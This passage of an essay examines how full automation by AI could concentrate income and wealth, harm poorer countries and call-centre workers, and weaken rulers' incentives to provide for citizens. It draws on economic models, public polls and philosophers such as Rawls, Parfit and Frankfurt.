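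The fact that machines become obsolete is a good reply to the claim that labour's share must vanish. But obsolescence may slow the concentration of ownership less than it seems to, because old chips lose value when the same money buys better ones. An investor who replaces them gets a more capable machine each time.

A capital share of 70% would also be enough to make income extraordinarily unequal. Suppose capital income had a Gini of 0.75 and wages, the other 30%, had a Gini of 0.40. If the same people were at the top of both distributions, the Gini for all income would be about 0.65, above the South African record, though workers could still be well paid.

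Wossnig, a computer scientist at University College London, gets a milder result in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026). The simulation follows 2,000 households while machines go from doing half of all tasks to about 95%. With no taxes or government, the wealth Gini rises from about 0.6 to about 0.63 and then levels off, and the richest 1% end up with roughly 24% of the wealth.

Two of the model's assumptions help to prevent ownership from continuing to concentrate. Capital and labour remain gross complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.6, so new machines still make workers more valuable. And in each period 2% of households die and are replaced by newcomers with little wealth, so family fortunes do not last. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to end this complementarity and better trusts to help family fortunes last longer.

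The result also depends heavily on how much returns differ between households. Wossnig's main case uses a standard deviation of five percentage points, based on research on actual households. At seven points, the Gini reaches 0.75 and the top 1% own 39% of wealth, while at three points the Gini is only 0.44. In the main case, wealth ends up less concentrated than it already is in the United States, so the simulation is more useful for studying what drives concentration than for predicting its level.

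Wossnig also models a country whose own residents hold the AI companies, which charge well above cost. Inequality rises, but the gains go to the richest tenth as a whole and barely change the share of the top 1%, because the simulation divides AI profits in proportion to people's total shareholdings. Actual stakes in AI companies are much more concentrated, as Musk's fortune illustrates.

### Who gains when AI gets cheaper?

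The developers of a new technology rarely keep most of the gains from it. Trammell and Patel give the example of railways, whose benefits went mostly to people buying and selling the goods that trains carried more cheaply. If AI companies compete hard enough, their customers could likewise get most of the gains.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. At a 13-fold annual decline, a job that costs $1,000 to do with AI today would cost $77 next year and about $6 the year after.

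Models with downloadable weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, add to the competitive pressure because anyone with suitable hardware can run them. According to The Record, a November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two House committees found that American companies of all sizes, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models of this kind. The chairs consider this a security risk and want to bar such models from federal contract work, a step that would weaken the competition. Amazon released an American alternative, Ergo, on 1 December. The Rundown AI reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%.

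AI companies' profits may hold up even as AI gets cheaper, since people may buy much more of it or pay extra for the best. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, expect broad access to basic AI agents but continued inequality in the most valuable uses. Companies can charge more for better reasoning, greater reliability or the right to run many agents at once. A student checking an essay may be happy with last year's model, but a bank negotiating against another bank's agents may pay a great deal for a slightly better one. Sharp and colleagues also see a more hopeful possibility, that cheap agents could let a start-up do work that used to take a large staff.

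Cheap AI helps people as buyers but can hurt them as workers, much as Ricardo said of machinery. Where AI can do a bookkeeper's entire job, a 13-fold drop in its cost also cuts the most an employer would pay the bookkeeper 13-fold. Rent and grocery prices will not fall nearly as fast.

### Would chips stay scarce?

When models are easy to copy, profits tend to go to whoever owns what is still scarce. Sharp and colleagues think that once anyone can download a model, the limits become compute, engineering capacity and the skill to use it, all of which favour organisations with money. Wossnig expects nearly the reverse. He thinks competition will hold down the return on chips because anyone can rent similar ones, while a trained model and its maker's reputation will earn a lasting markup because they are hard to reproduce.

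The evidence so far fits Sharp and colleagues' account better. Nvidia's H100 chip cost more to rent in mid-2026 than three years earlier. Wossnig acknowledges that the leading AI developers run at a loss and that the markup in his model is a prediction. But chips and data centres are manufactured goods, and high prices encourage companies to make more of them. The shortage is likely to move to whatever takes longest to expand, such as chip factories or electricity supply, and in the very long run to land.

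Competition can remove the extra profit that comes from scarcity or market power, but not the ordinary return people need to invest at all. Trammell and Patel's argument depends only on that ordinary return. Under full automation, even if competition left Nvidia earning no more than that, nearly all income would still go to people who owned machines or land, and someone who owned neither would earn nothing in the market.

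## What would happen to countries that own few machines?

A rich country could tax the owners of machines to support the rest of its population, but most of the world's people live in countries that own little of the AI industry. An American tax on AI fortunes wouldn't help them unless Americans chose to send the money abroad. If their workers could no longer earn a wage, whole countries could be left with little income from either labor or capital.

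### How poor countries have caught up

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel's explanation is that rich countries have to develop new technology to grow, while poor countries have plenty of labour that they use badly, so they can grow by importing existing equipment and methods.

Suppose a sewing machine lets one worker make shirts worth $100 a day after the cost of cloth. In a country where the daily wage is $150, the owner loses money. In a country where it is $10, the owner keeps $90, so investors send machines there, and wages rise as factories compete for workers. A machine that needs no operator earns $100 a day in either country, so low wages no longer attract investors.

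South Korea is the classic example of a poor country catching up with rich ones. Half a century ago, advisers told it that its comparative advantage was growing rice, according to Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*. It industrialised instead. Like its neighbours, it began by exporting simple goods made with cheap labour and moved on to more complex ones, which brought in jobs, foreign currency, tax revenue and know-how at the same time. Korinek and Stiglitz expect AI to close this route, because the jobs that companies can move abroad are often the easiest to automate. They also recall that the economist Gunnar Myrdal predicted in the 1960s that Asia would never develop, which is a reason to be careful with forecasts like theirs.

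Trammell and Patel expect that after full automation, countries' relative incomes per person will stay roughly proportional to the capital they started with. If one country starts with $200,000 of capital per person and another with $10,000, and capital grows by 15% a year in both, the first will always be 20 times richer. But the second will pass the first one's starting level within 22 years. The poorer country's failure to catch up would not necessarily leave anyone in want, provided that its people own its capital and share the income from it.

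### A richer world with poorer countries

Korinek and Stiglitz also describe how automation could make a country poorer in absolute terms while world output grows. In their model, a poor country owns nothing but labour. It exports labour-intensive goods to rich countries, which combine them with capital, so its income depends on what the world pays for labour:

wage = (1 − α) × k^α

Here k is the world's capital per worker and α is capital's share of income. Automation raises α, which pushes the wage up by increasing total output and down by reducing labour's share of it. The table shows what happens when capital's share rises from 40% to 50%.

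| Capital per worker (model units) | World output | Capital's income | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +12% | +40% | −7% |
| 10 | +26% | +57% | +5% |

In the first row, a country whose only income comes from labour loses 7% of that income while the world gains 12%. In the second, capital is so abundant that the extra output outweighs labour's smaller share, so the country's income rises. Because the units are arbitrary, the model shows that such a loss is possible but not which row is closer to today's world.

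The loss may also be temporary. Higher profits encourage owners to build more machines, which eventually makes workers better off if labour and capital are the only inputs and interest rates return to their old level. But if land or minerals are also scarce, their owners can take all of the gain and more, and wages can stay lower permanently. Barnett and Restrepo disagree on much the same point.

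The most worrying case is a densely populated country that exports textiles and imports food. If machines elsewhere make textiles more cheaply, its workers can buy less food with each day's work, and their pay could fall below subsistence. Farming would be a poor fallback, because the country began importing food partly because it lacked land.

### Why natural resources are a weak substitute

Some poor countries have oil, metals or sunny land that would be valuable in an automated economy. American companies are already building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there. But natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, so even owning every mine and oil well on Earth would give the poorest countries only about that share.

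The poorest countries also don't own all the resources in their territory. Trammell and Patel cite Piketty's figure that foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources. If the same were true everywhere in this example, their share would drop to 2.5%.

Korinek and Stiglitz add that AI could reduce demand for some resources by helping factories and transport networks waste less. An oil exporter that buys its food abroad would then be in the same trouble as the textile exporter. In 2021 they thought that AI would probably lower energy demand on balance, despite the energy that data centres use. Data centres' electricity use has grown rapidly since then, which makes this less certain, and energy exporters may do better than Korinek and Stiglitz feared, at least for a while.

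### Where the income goes

A poor country might have many machines within its borders, because companies can build factories almost anywhere once they no longer need skilled workers, as Trammell and Patel point out. But the factories' earnings would go to their owners, even if those owners live abroad.

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) use an equation for a country's disposable income that counts only the part of capital and AI income its residents own. To see how this affects taxes, suppose South is a poor country whose foreign investors all live in North, and South taxes its residents' income at 30%.

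| South | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 150 |
| Wages | 60 | 15 |
| Income from capital that residents own | 30 | 35 |
| Income paid to owners in North | 10 | 100 |
| Residents' total income | 90 | 50 |
| Tax revenue | 27 | 15 |

South produces 50% more, but its residents' income and its tax revenue both fall by 44%. The government has less money just when more people need help. If it could also tax the northern owners at 30%, it would collect 45, compared with 30 from the same taxes before AI. The owners could respond by building their next factory elsewhere, so proposals for such taxes usually come with calls for international agreements.

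Growiec and colleagues note that when the income from capital goes abroad, inequality among a country's own residents can fall, because fewer of them are rich. A falling Gini coefficient in South would not be good news if most people there were also getting poorer.

Compensating people who lose from a new technology is much harder between countries than within one. Korinek and Stiglitz observe that the winners could in principle compensate the losers, but no system exists for doing this across borders. They would welcome a universal basic income that covered everyone in the world. Their example of the usual kind of scheme is Alaska's, which pays a dividend from the state's oil fund only to Alaskans.

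### When a local accountant buys foreign AI

Income can leave a country even if foreigners own nothing there. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Burning the Bridge*, gives the example of an accounting firm that hands work to a foreign AI agent. Its customers are still local, but part of what they pay now goes to a supplier abroad. The country now imports a service it used to produce, and it has to pay for it with exports.

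Suppose people in a country spend 30% of their income on tradable goods, 40% on local services that AI could help provide, and 30% on services that only humans provide. The country makes 30 units of tradable goods, and its total income is 100. Then a quarter of the spending on services that AI could help provide, or 10% of total income, starts going to foreign AI companies. The 30 units now have to cover that 10% as well as the 30% spent on tradable goods, so income falls to 75. To keep income at 100, the country would have to make 40 units of tradable goods, a third more than before.

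People could still end up better off, because AI makes the services they buy cheaper. If other prices stayed the same, the price of these services would have to fall by about half for residents to buy as much with 75 as they used to buy with 100.

This calculation applies when wages are already as low as people will accept, so displaced workers drop out of paid work. If wages can still fall, exporters can hire some of these workers and produce more. Using accounts for Brazil from before generative AI, Levy Yeyati estimates that more AI in local services would reduce the value produced at home if foreign suppliers kept more than about 15% of the cost saving, even if the AI cost them almost nothing to run. For exporters the threshold is about 66%, because cheaper production lets them sell more abroad. The actual share is unknown. Open models and rapidly falling AI prices should keep it low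 as long as suppliers compete, but suppliers could charge more later if local firms lose the ability to do the work themselves.

Displaced workers might also turn to informal work, which has no formal contract, such as street trading. In the simulations of *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), cheaper imported technology pushes people out of formal jobs, but demand for informal goods rises enough to protect their real wages. Informal work would then help people support themselves, as the no-AGI zone does in Restrepo's argument. It would not help the government much, since informal earnings are hard to tax.

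### Call centres

Call centres are an early test, because they sell cheap labour to rich countries and AI can do much of the work. Worldwide call centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026). It has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest one. The data begin in 2009 and show no earlier year-on-year fall.

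Other office work in middle-income countries is still growing, and call centre employment there grew with it until ChatGPT was released, so a general slump is unlikely to explain the change in call centre employment since then. But the growing jobs offer limited help to people leaving call centres. Only 10.8% of those who move go into technical support, software or similar roles, where median pay is 7–13% higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

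The Philippines, one of the countries with the most to lose, has done better. *AI was supposed to kill this industry*, by the economist Punongbayan, reports that the country's contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million. But the wider outsourcing sector, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, had aimed for 2.5 million by 2028 and now expects at most 2.14 million. Punongbayan thinks the old target was too ambitious, since it required growth of 9.6% a year and the sector grew by 3.7% in 2025. He adds that employment might have grown faster without AI, and that proposed American restrictions on offshoring could also be discouraging clients.

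The two sets of figures are compatible because they cover different periods and the Philippine total includes work other than answering calls. The worldwide decline also began in high-income countries, where replacing a worker saves an employer more money. AI may even help cheaper workers compete at first. Fortune (2026) cites research which found that automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. It also quotes the economist Emma Harrington, who suggests that easier translation now makes labour easier to trade across borders too.

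This advantage would last only while the job needs a person. An American company that moves its call centre to Manila saves most of the American wage for each job. Once an AI system can handle the whole call, the company won't pay a worker in Manila or America more than the system costs.

### Forecasts of divergence

Economists at international institutions mostly expect AI to widen the gap between countries. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) uses an International Monetary Fund model to estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Better access and preparation would narrow the difference but probably not remove it. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues) reaches a similar conclusion about the short run from data on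 56 economies and 16 industries. It attributes the difference partly to advanced economies doing more of the knowledge work that generative AI helps with.

These forecasts are much milder than Korinek and Stiglitz's warning. If AI raised incomes by 10% in rich countries and 4% in poor ones, the gap would widen, but people in both would be better off. UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) estimates that AI could add about two percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific. The United Nations agency warns that AI could undo decades of convergence if governments fail to act, but it expects countries that invest in skills, computing power and sound government to benefit.

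Poorer countries differ in how much they already use AI. Nearly 70% of the world's 1.2 billion AI users live in developing countries, according to UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence*. But in many low-income countries only about one in twenty people use AI, compared with two in three in some rich economies.

### Cheap expertise where experts are scarce

The hopeful case is that AI could supply the expertise poor countries lack. An AI system that diagnoses illness competes with doctors in a rich city, but in a village hours from the nearest clinic it might provide the first medical advice anyone can get, and it takes nobody's job. The same is true of an AI tutor in a school with too few teachers, or advice on crop disease for a farmer who has never met an agronomist. These gains could be large even if they barely show up in national income, because the advice would cost so little.

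In a 2025 study that Punongbayan cites, an AI assistant helped customer support workers solve 15% more problems per hour, and less experienced workers gained the most. A clinic staffed by newly trained nurses might benefit similarly. But it is much harder to measure whether a patient has been cured than whether a complaint has been closed, and a confident wrong answer from the AI does more harm in a clinic.

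Some governments already use AI to improve public services. Bangkok's platform for reporting local problems has handled nearly 600,000 complaints, according to UNDP. That figure measures how much people use the service, but not how much faster the city now fixes problems such as broken street lights.

Access to AI is a harder problem than its price, because a cheaper model doesn't help someone without a phone or electricity. UNDP reports that smartphone ownership in South Asia is up to 40% lower among women than among men. People also need the means to act on the advice they get. An AI system may correctly diagnose malaria, but the patient still needs money to buy the drug.

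## If everyone had enough, would the gap still matter?

The worry about AI and wealth has an absolute version, in which most people cannot buy what they need, and a relative version, in which they can but have far less than the owners of the machines. Someone who cares only about the absolute version can accept almost any gap as long as everyone has enough. Some well-informed people expect full automation to lead to roughly that outcome, with a large gap but everyone's needs met.

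### Falling wages and rising living standards

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, agree that full automation would make wages collapse, perhaps below subsistence. They still expect most people to become vastly better off, because people also live on investments, rent and government payments. The three founded Mechanize, which aims to automate all work as soon as possible, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. They have an obvious interest in the conclusion, but their argument deserves an answer on its merits.

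Their main precedent is child labour. Children in farming societies often started helping at age five, because their families could not afford to let them play. Machines made families richer, parents stopped sending children to work, and governments built schools and outlawed most child labour. Barnett and colleagues expect adults to stop working for similar reasons. They add that public social spending in developed countries has grown from less than 10% of GDP in the early twentieth century to 15–35% now.

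But children who stopped working had parents with wages, whereas an adult whose wage has collapsed will usually need support from a stranger with an income.

Their other comparison is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce. Citizens get a minimum pension of more than $5,700 a month and can retire at 50. Barnett and colleagues think humanity would be like the citizens, with trillions of AI workers in place of the migrants. Qatar shows how well people can live on other people's work, but also that living in a rich country isn't enough, since the migrants live there too and can't get most of its welfare benefits.

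Barnett and colleagues accept that people with almost no capital might live dreary lives "and perhaps even starve", but they consider this risk quite small for citizens of rich democracies. They point out that most families own something. But in a June 2026 poll (Economist/YouGov, 2026), 63% of American adults said they had no money in shares or mutual funds, and 22% said it would be impossible to pay an unexpected $1,000 bill. (The 63% is higher than the 42% who owned no shares in 2022, probably because some people forget what their retirement accounts hold.) If savings of $50,000 grew tenfold along with the economy, a 5% return would pay $25,000 a year, while savings of $1,000 would pay $500. For a large part of the population, the optimistic case therefore depends on government payments.

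### A tenth of a much larger output

If output per person grows tenfold, such payments would need only one tenth of it, shared equally, to give everyone today's average income.

| Growth in output per person | Share that gives everyone today's average | Share that gives everyone half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 50% | 25% |
| 10-fold | 10% | 5% |
| 100-fold | 1% | 0.5% |

Barnett and colleagues call tenfold economic growth a very conservative estimate. They calculate that if tax revenue grew in proportion, the United States could lower its retirement age to 18 and pay every adult over $150,000 a year. With about 270 million adults, that would cost about $40 trillion a year, roughly 13% of an economy ten times today's size. Developed countries already spend a larger share on social programmes.

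American output is now about $90,000 per person. Suppose it grows tenfold, with one tenth split equally among everyone and the rest going to a small group of owners who each get a million times as much as an ordinary person. There would be about 3,000 owners with $90 billion a year each, and some 340 million other people with $90,000 each. The Gini coefficient would be 0.90, the same as on the automated island where Ada owned everything and her nine neighbours had nothing, although here most people would be comfortable.

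The calculation depends above all on the tenth being shared. Whether the people in charge would have any reason to share it is a separate problem. The calculation also treats all output as spending money. Part of today's $90,000 pays for schools, hospitals, roads and new equipment, so if the tenth had to cover those too, people would receive much less in cash. It also assumes $90,000 would still buy what it buys now.

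### Goods that growth cannot multiply

Robots can build any number of houses, but only so many can be next to the same park. The economist Fred Hirsch, in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), called things like this positional goods. Who gets them depends on how much each person can spend compared with others. A place at the most sought-after school is another example. If everyone's income doubles, the same families get in and pay more.

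Land could be a serious problem for the comfortable majority. In the production formula used earlier, land keeps a 10% share of income however large the economy gets, so an average share of the country's land rents for $9,000 a year now and would rent for $90,000 after tenfold growth, which is everything an ordinary person would receive. If land's share is only 5%, the rent would be $45,000. People would respond by living on less land or moving somewhere cheaper, and machines would make most other things cheaper. But some people might be able to afford an excellent house and still be unable to afford land for it near their family.

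*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, predicts that land on Earth and authentic old objects would become far more valuable in a much richer society. It suggests that unequal access to such prestige goods is not an especially harmful inequality. That seems right for antique vases, but not for land that people need in order to live near their relatives.

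What counts as enough can also rise with other people's wealth, so a large gap can sometimes leave people without enough. Adam Smith observed in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, while an English day labourer of his own time would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. The economist Amartya Sen generalised the point in *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (1983), arguing that having less money than others can leave a person unable to do basic things. For example, if landlords and banks came to deal only with customers' AI agents, someone without a good agent might struggle to rent a flat.

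### Sufficiency and priority

Suppose the $90,000 does cover everything people need, including somewhere decent to live. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt would see nothing wrong with the gap itself. He argued in a 1987 essay, and again in *On Inequality* (2015), that "what is morally important is that each should have enough." He thought a person has enough when it is reasonable for them to be content with the money they have, which means having more than they need to survive. He accepted that inequality can have bad effects, such as giving the rich too much political influence, but denied that it is bad in itself.

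Frankfurt also considered people who resent having less because it suggests someone has failed to treat them with respect. In *On Inequality*, he distinguishes complaints about disrespect from complaints about inequality, and thinks people exaggerate the importance of equality partly because they confuse the two.

Halving the owners' incomes would add $405,000 a year to everyone else's, if output held up, and still leave each owner with $45 billion a year. An awkward consequence of his doctrine of sufficiency is that it gives no reason to do this if $90,000 is already enough.

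The philosopher Derek Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, discusses the priority view, which does give a reason to redistribute. On this view, benefits matter more the worse off the people who receive them are, and people's claims don't lapse once they have enough. Ordinary people in the example are well off by today's standards but much worse off than the owners, so a benefit to them counts for more. An extra $1,000 would probably also benefit them more than it would benefit an owner. But the gap itself is not objectionable on the priority view. If nothing the owners gave up could help anyone else, there would be no reason to take anything from them.

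Parfit contrasts this with the belief that it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. This belief faces the levelling-down objection. If a solar storm destroyed the owners' machines while a separate system kept paying everyone else their $90,000, the owners would lose almost everything and nobody would gain. Yet if inequality is bad in itself, the storm would have made the world better in one respect, which many people find absurd.

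Most egalitarians also care about people's welfare, so they can say that the storm made things worse overall. Parfit (2012) replied that this does not answer the objection, because a moral theory can also be implausible in its claims about what makes an outcome better or worse. Larry Temkin resists the objection in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*. He thinks it relies on the assumption that an outcome cannot be better or worse in any respect unless it is better or worse for somebody. But if sinners fared better than saints in the afterlife, that would seem unjust even if nobody would be better off otherwise.

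Another of Parfit's examples helps identify what people dislike about the gap. He imagines two halves of humanity on either side of an ocean that nobody has crossed. In one version of this world, half the people are at a welfare level of 100 and half at 200. In the other, everyone is at 140. The unequal world has the higher average, and its inequality cannot cause envy or give one half power over the other, since neither half knows the other exists. Anyone who still prefers the equal world for the sake of equality must think that inequality is bad in itself.

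The Astral Codex Ten post describes a similar future, in which the very rich live together on their own planet and the average person never meets anyone of a different wealth level. If the owners' $90 billion seems much less objectionable once they have moved to another star, the objection was mainly to what their wealth does to other people.

### Would the gap benefit the worst off?

John Rawls proposed a stricter test in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His difference principle allows inequality only if it works to the greatest benefit of the people who have least. An unequal arrangement fails this test if those people would do better under another workable one, even if they are already comfortable or richer than their grandparents were.

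In the example, suppose raising the shared part from 10% to 20% discouraged investment so much that output fell by a quarter. Ordinary people would still get $135,000 instead of $90,000, so the difference principle would require the change. The owners could defend the 10% share only if raising it to 20% would cut output by half or more.

The usual defence of high incomes is that they encourage talented people to work hard. This defence would be much weaker under full automation, because a robot does the same work however much its owner earns. Owners might still invest less or move their machines abroad if they earned less, which could justify some inequality, but it is hard to believe that it could justify an income ratio of a million to one.

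Rawls also required fair equality of opportunity, meaning that people with the same talent and motivation should have the same prospects whatever family they come from. The Astral Codex Ten post addresses the fear that AI would make this impossible. If AI did the work of company founders as well as employees, a family's position would depend on what it already owned. The post argues that the ranking probably would not freeze completely. Voters might tax fortunes enough to make them grow more slowly than the economy. And if investments grew 1,000-fold in a year, someone who saved half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million. But that would create a new gap between people who had started saving early and everyone born later.

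Rawls would have considered even a generous payment inadequate. In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), he rejected welfare-state capitalism, which guarantees a decent minimum but lets a small class own nearly all the means of production. One alternative he favoured was a property-owning democracy, which spreads productive assets and skills widely from the start instead of correcting incomes afterwards. Under full automation, skills would earn very little, so a property-owning democracy would have to rely almost entirely on spreading assets.

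Rawls took the idea from the economist James Meade, who was thinking about automation. In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), Meade imagined a country where automated industries needed few workers, a handful of people owned nearly everything, and many others worked as their butlers and kitchen maids. He called it the "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise".

### Standing and power

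Elizabeth Anderson argued in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) that philosophers had paid too much attention to how goods are divided. She thinks the purpose of equality is to end oppression and let people live together as equals, without anyone having to bow and scrape to others. Once everyone has what they need for that, she finds further differences in income much less troubling. She would accept larger differences where money is harder to turn into status and influence.

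She could therefore accept the owners' $90 billion if it bought them only yachts, but probably not if it also bought newspapers, schools and the deference of officials. It would be very hard to stop owners from buying such influence if their incomes were a million times an ordinary person's. If each owner spent 1% of a year's income on politics, the total would be about $2.8 trillion, roughly a tenth of America's annual output today.

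Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) explains why the source of the $90,000 matters as much as the amount. It defines freedom as the absence of domination, and a person is dominated if someone else can interfere in their life at will. A slave with a kind master may never be whipped but is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel at any time. If the owners hand out the $90,000 voluntarily, ordinary people are in a similar position and have good reason to watch what they say about the owners. They are much freer if they are entitled to the same amount under a law that the owners cannot change.

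T. M. Scanlon doubts that one principle can explain everything wrong with inequality. In *Why Does Inequality Matter?* (2018), he gives six possible objections to it. Inequality can humiliate people, give the rich control over other people's lives, undermine equality of opportunity or make politics unfair. It can also come from a government that gives some citizens better services than others without good reason, or from economic institutions that nobody can justify to those who do badly under them.

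A society could answer some of these objections without changing the million-to-one ratio, for example by running equally good schools everywhere and banning political donations. The last objection would be the hardest to answer. The owners would have to explain why the law lets them keep nine tenths of what the machines produce, and having bought the shares early is a weak justification to give someone born afterwards.

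### A claim to the Earth

An older argument is that everyone has some claim to natural resources, because nobody made them. John Locke argued in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that people may come to own land by working it, at least where they leave "enough, and as good" for others. He believed private farming benefited even people without land, and wrote that a king in America lived worse than a day labourer in England. He also thought someone in extreme want had a right to a share of other people's surplus.

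Robert Nozick gave Locke's condition a weaker reading in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The first owner does not have to leave as much land for others, as long as his ownership does not make them worse off than they would be if everyone could still use the land freely. Since most people would be very poor without private property, this standard is easy to meet, and $90,000 a year meets it many times over. Nozick also rejected judging a distribution by its pattern. If the owners acquired their machines fairly, he would let them keep the whole output.

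But even his version has limits. Nozick says that the owner of the only waterhole in a desert may not charge whatever they like, even if the others dried up through no fault of the owner. If the owners of AI systems bid up land until other people could not grow or buy food, those owners would be in much the same position. His principles therefore give some protection against the absolute version of the concern, but almost none against the relative one.

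Thomas Paine drew a far more generous conclusion in *Agrarian Justice* (1797). He regarded the uncultivated Earth as the common property of the human race, so he argued that farmers own the improvements they make but owe everyone else a ground rent for the land itself. He proposed a fund, financed by an inheritance tax, that would pay every person £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50. The £15 would be enough to buy a cow and some tools as a start in life. Rich people would receive the money too, because Paine saw it as compensation for their lost inheritance of the land, not charity.

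A ground rent could be large in an automated economy. If natural resources earned 5% of American income after tenfold growth, dividing that money equally would give each person $45,000 a year. At 10%, each person would get the full $90,000 without any tax on machines.

Paine's reasoning also applies across borders, since he said the Earth belonged to the human race and not to each nation separately. World output is around $14,000 per person. If it grew tenfold, 5% of it would give everyone alive about $7,000 a year, or $19 a day. More than 800 million people now live on less than $3 a day. No existing institution could collect or distribute the money.

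### Do people mind having less than others?

Research on happiness suggests that people care about their relative position, though not only about that. For *Is More Always Better?*, Solnick and Hemenway (1998) surveyed students and staff at Harvard's school of public health. About half said they would rather earn $50,000 where others earned $25,000 than $100,000 where others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. Far fewer would accept less holiday time to have more than other people. The choices were hypothetical, and the respondents were not typical of the general population.

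Luttmer (2005), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, found in American survey data that people with the same income reported being less happy if their neighbours earned more. A rise in the neighbours' earnings lowered their reported happiness about as much as an equal fall in their own.

In an experiment reported in *Inequality at Work* (2012), Card, Mas and colleagues told randomly chosen University of California employees about a website that listed everybody's salary. Those who earned less than the typical colleague became less satisfied with their pay and jobs, while those who earned more became no more satisfied.

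These studies are about neighbours and colleagues. In the example, there is about one owner for every 110,000 people and everyone else has the same basic income, so an ordinary person might make fewer painful comparisons than today. But people would still notice the owners if they appeared in the news every day or bought up the coast.

Money also seems to matter to people apart from how they compare with others. Stevenson and Wolfers (2013) found no sign of an income beyond which people stop becoming more satisfied with their lives. Starmans, Sheskin and Bloom (2017), in *Why People Prefer Unequal Societies*, conclude that unfairness bothers people more than inequality does. That conclusion fits Scanlon's view better than the belief that inequality is bad in itself. How people think the owners got rich may therefore affect their reaction more than the size of the gap.

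### Who the public expects to gain

In October 2025 the public relations firm Edelman asked more than 5,000 people to choose the likelier of two outcomes. Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) gives the percentage who expected people like them to be left behind by generative AI rather than gain any real advantage from it:

| Country | Poorest quarter | Middle half | Richest quarter |
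|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 71% | 60% | 38% |
| United States | 65% | 50% | 47% |
| Germany | 59% | 50% | 40% |
| China | 36% | 25% | 21% |
| Brazil | 33% | 35% | 22% |

"Left behind" could mean getting poorer or just gaining less than others, and it is unclear from the answers which people had in mind.

More recent American polls show at least as much pessimism. In May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 64% of respondents thought AI was unlikely to create economic gains that benefit everyone, and only 8% thought it very likely. People under 30 were more hopeful than older people about shared gains, but more worried that AI would replace jobs their families depend on. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) reports that 51% of workers expect AI at work to benefit only or mostly owners and executives, while 6% expect most or all of the benefits to go to workers. Groundwork is a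 progressive campaign group, but the polling company Ipsos ran the survey.

Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, reports an October survey of over 7,300 American adults. Those who thought AI would speed up economic growth outnumbered those who disagreed by 10 percentage points, but those who doubted it would create more jobs outnumbered those who expected it to by 30. These expectations are close to what Barnett and colleagues predict for output and work, but the public is much less confident about the payments.

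Most Americans also want the government to act. In a June Economist/YouGov poll, 53% wanted policies to reduce the gap between the richest and poorest, and 21% did not. In the same poll, 38% said a privileged background does more than hard work to explain why some people are richer, and 19% said the opposite. *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (InvestmentNews, 2026) reports that nearly seven in ten would support making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund. Support for such a drastic measure might shrink once opponents campaigned against it, though it was still 64% when the question mentioned that Senator Bernie Sanders backed it.

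Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* reports that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents think everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate. Almost every group's first choice was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits. The youngest respondents leaned towards public ownership stakes, transfers of shares and retraining, which are closer to what Rawls and Meade had in mind.

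## Would the powerful still have reasons to provide for everyone else?

Most Americans want a share of the wealth AI creates. Whether they get it depends on what the people who run governments and companies would gain or lose by providing it. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI will remove most of the reasons the powerful have for investing in ordinary people. If they are right, losing their wages would also make people less likely to receive support.

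### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine think states and companies look after people because people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power. Software companies pay programmers high salaries and offer perks such as laundry service because a rival would otherwise hire them. Governments build schools partly because educated workers pay more tax and partly because voters would punish them for closing schools.

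Suppose a year of school costs $10,000 and raises the pupil's lifetime taxes by $15,000. Even a ruler who cared only about revenue would pay for it. Once machines do all the work, that year of school adds nothing to later taxes, so the ruler would rather save the $10,000. Parents might still prefer a human teacher, as Imas expects, but Drago and Laine reply that the government would no longer have an economic reason to fund the school.

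They also expect AI to make people less of a threat to those in power. Automated surveillance could detect nearly all serious opposition, and cheap armed drones could defeat an uprising. A government that got its money from AI companies and its security from machines could then ignore most of its citizens, who would have to rely on charity.

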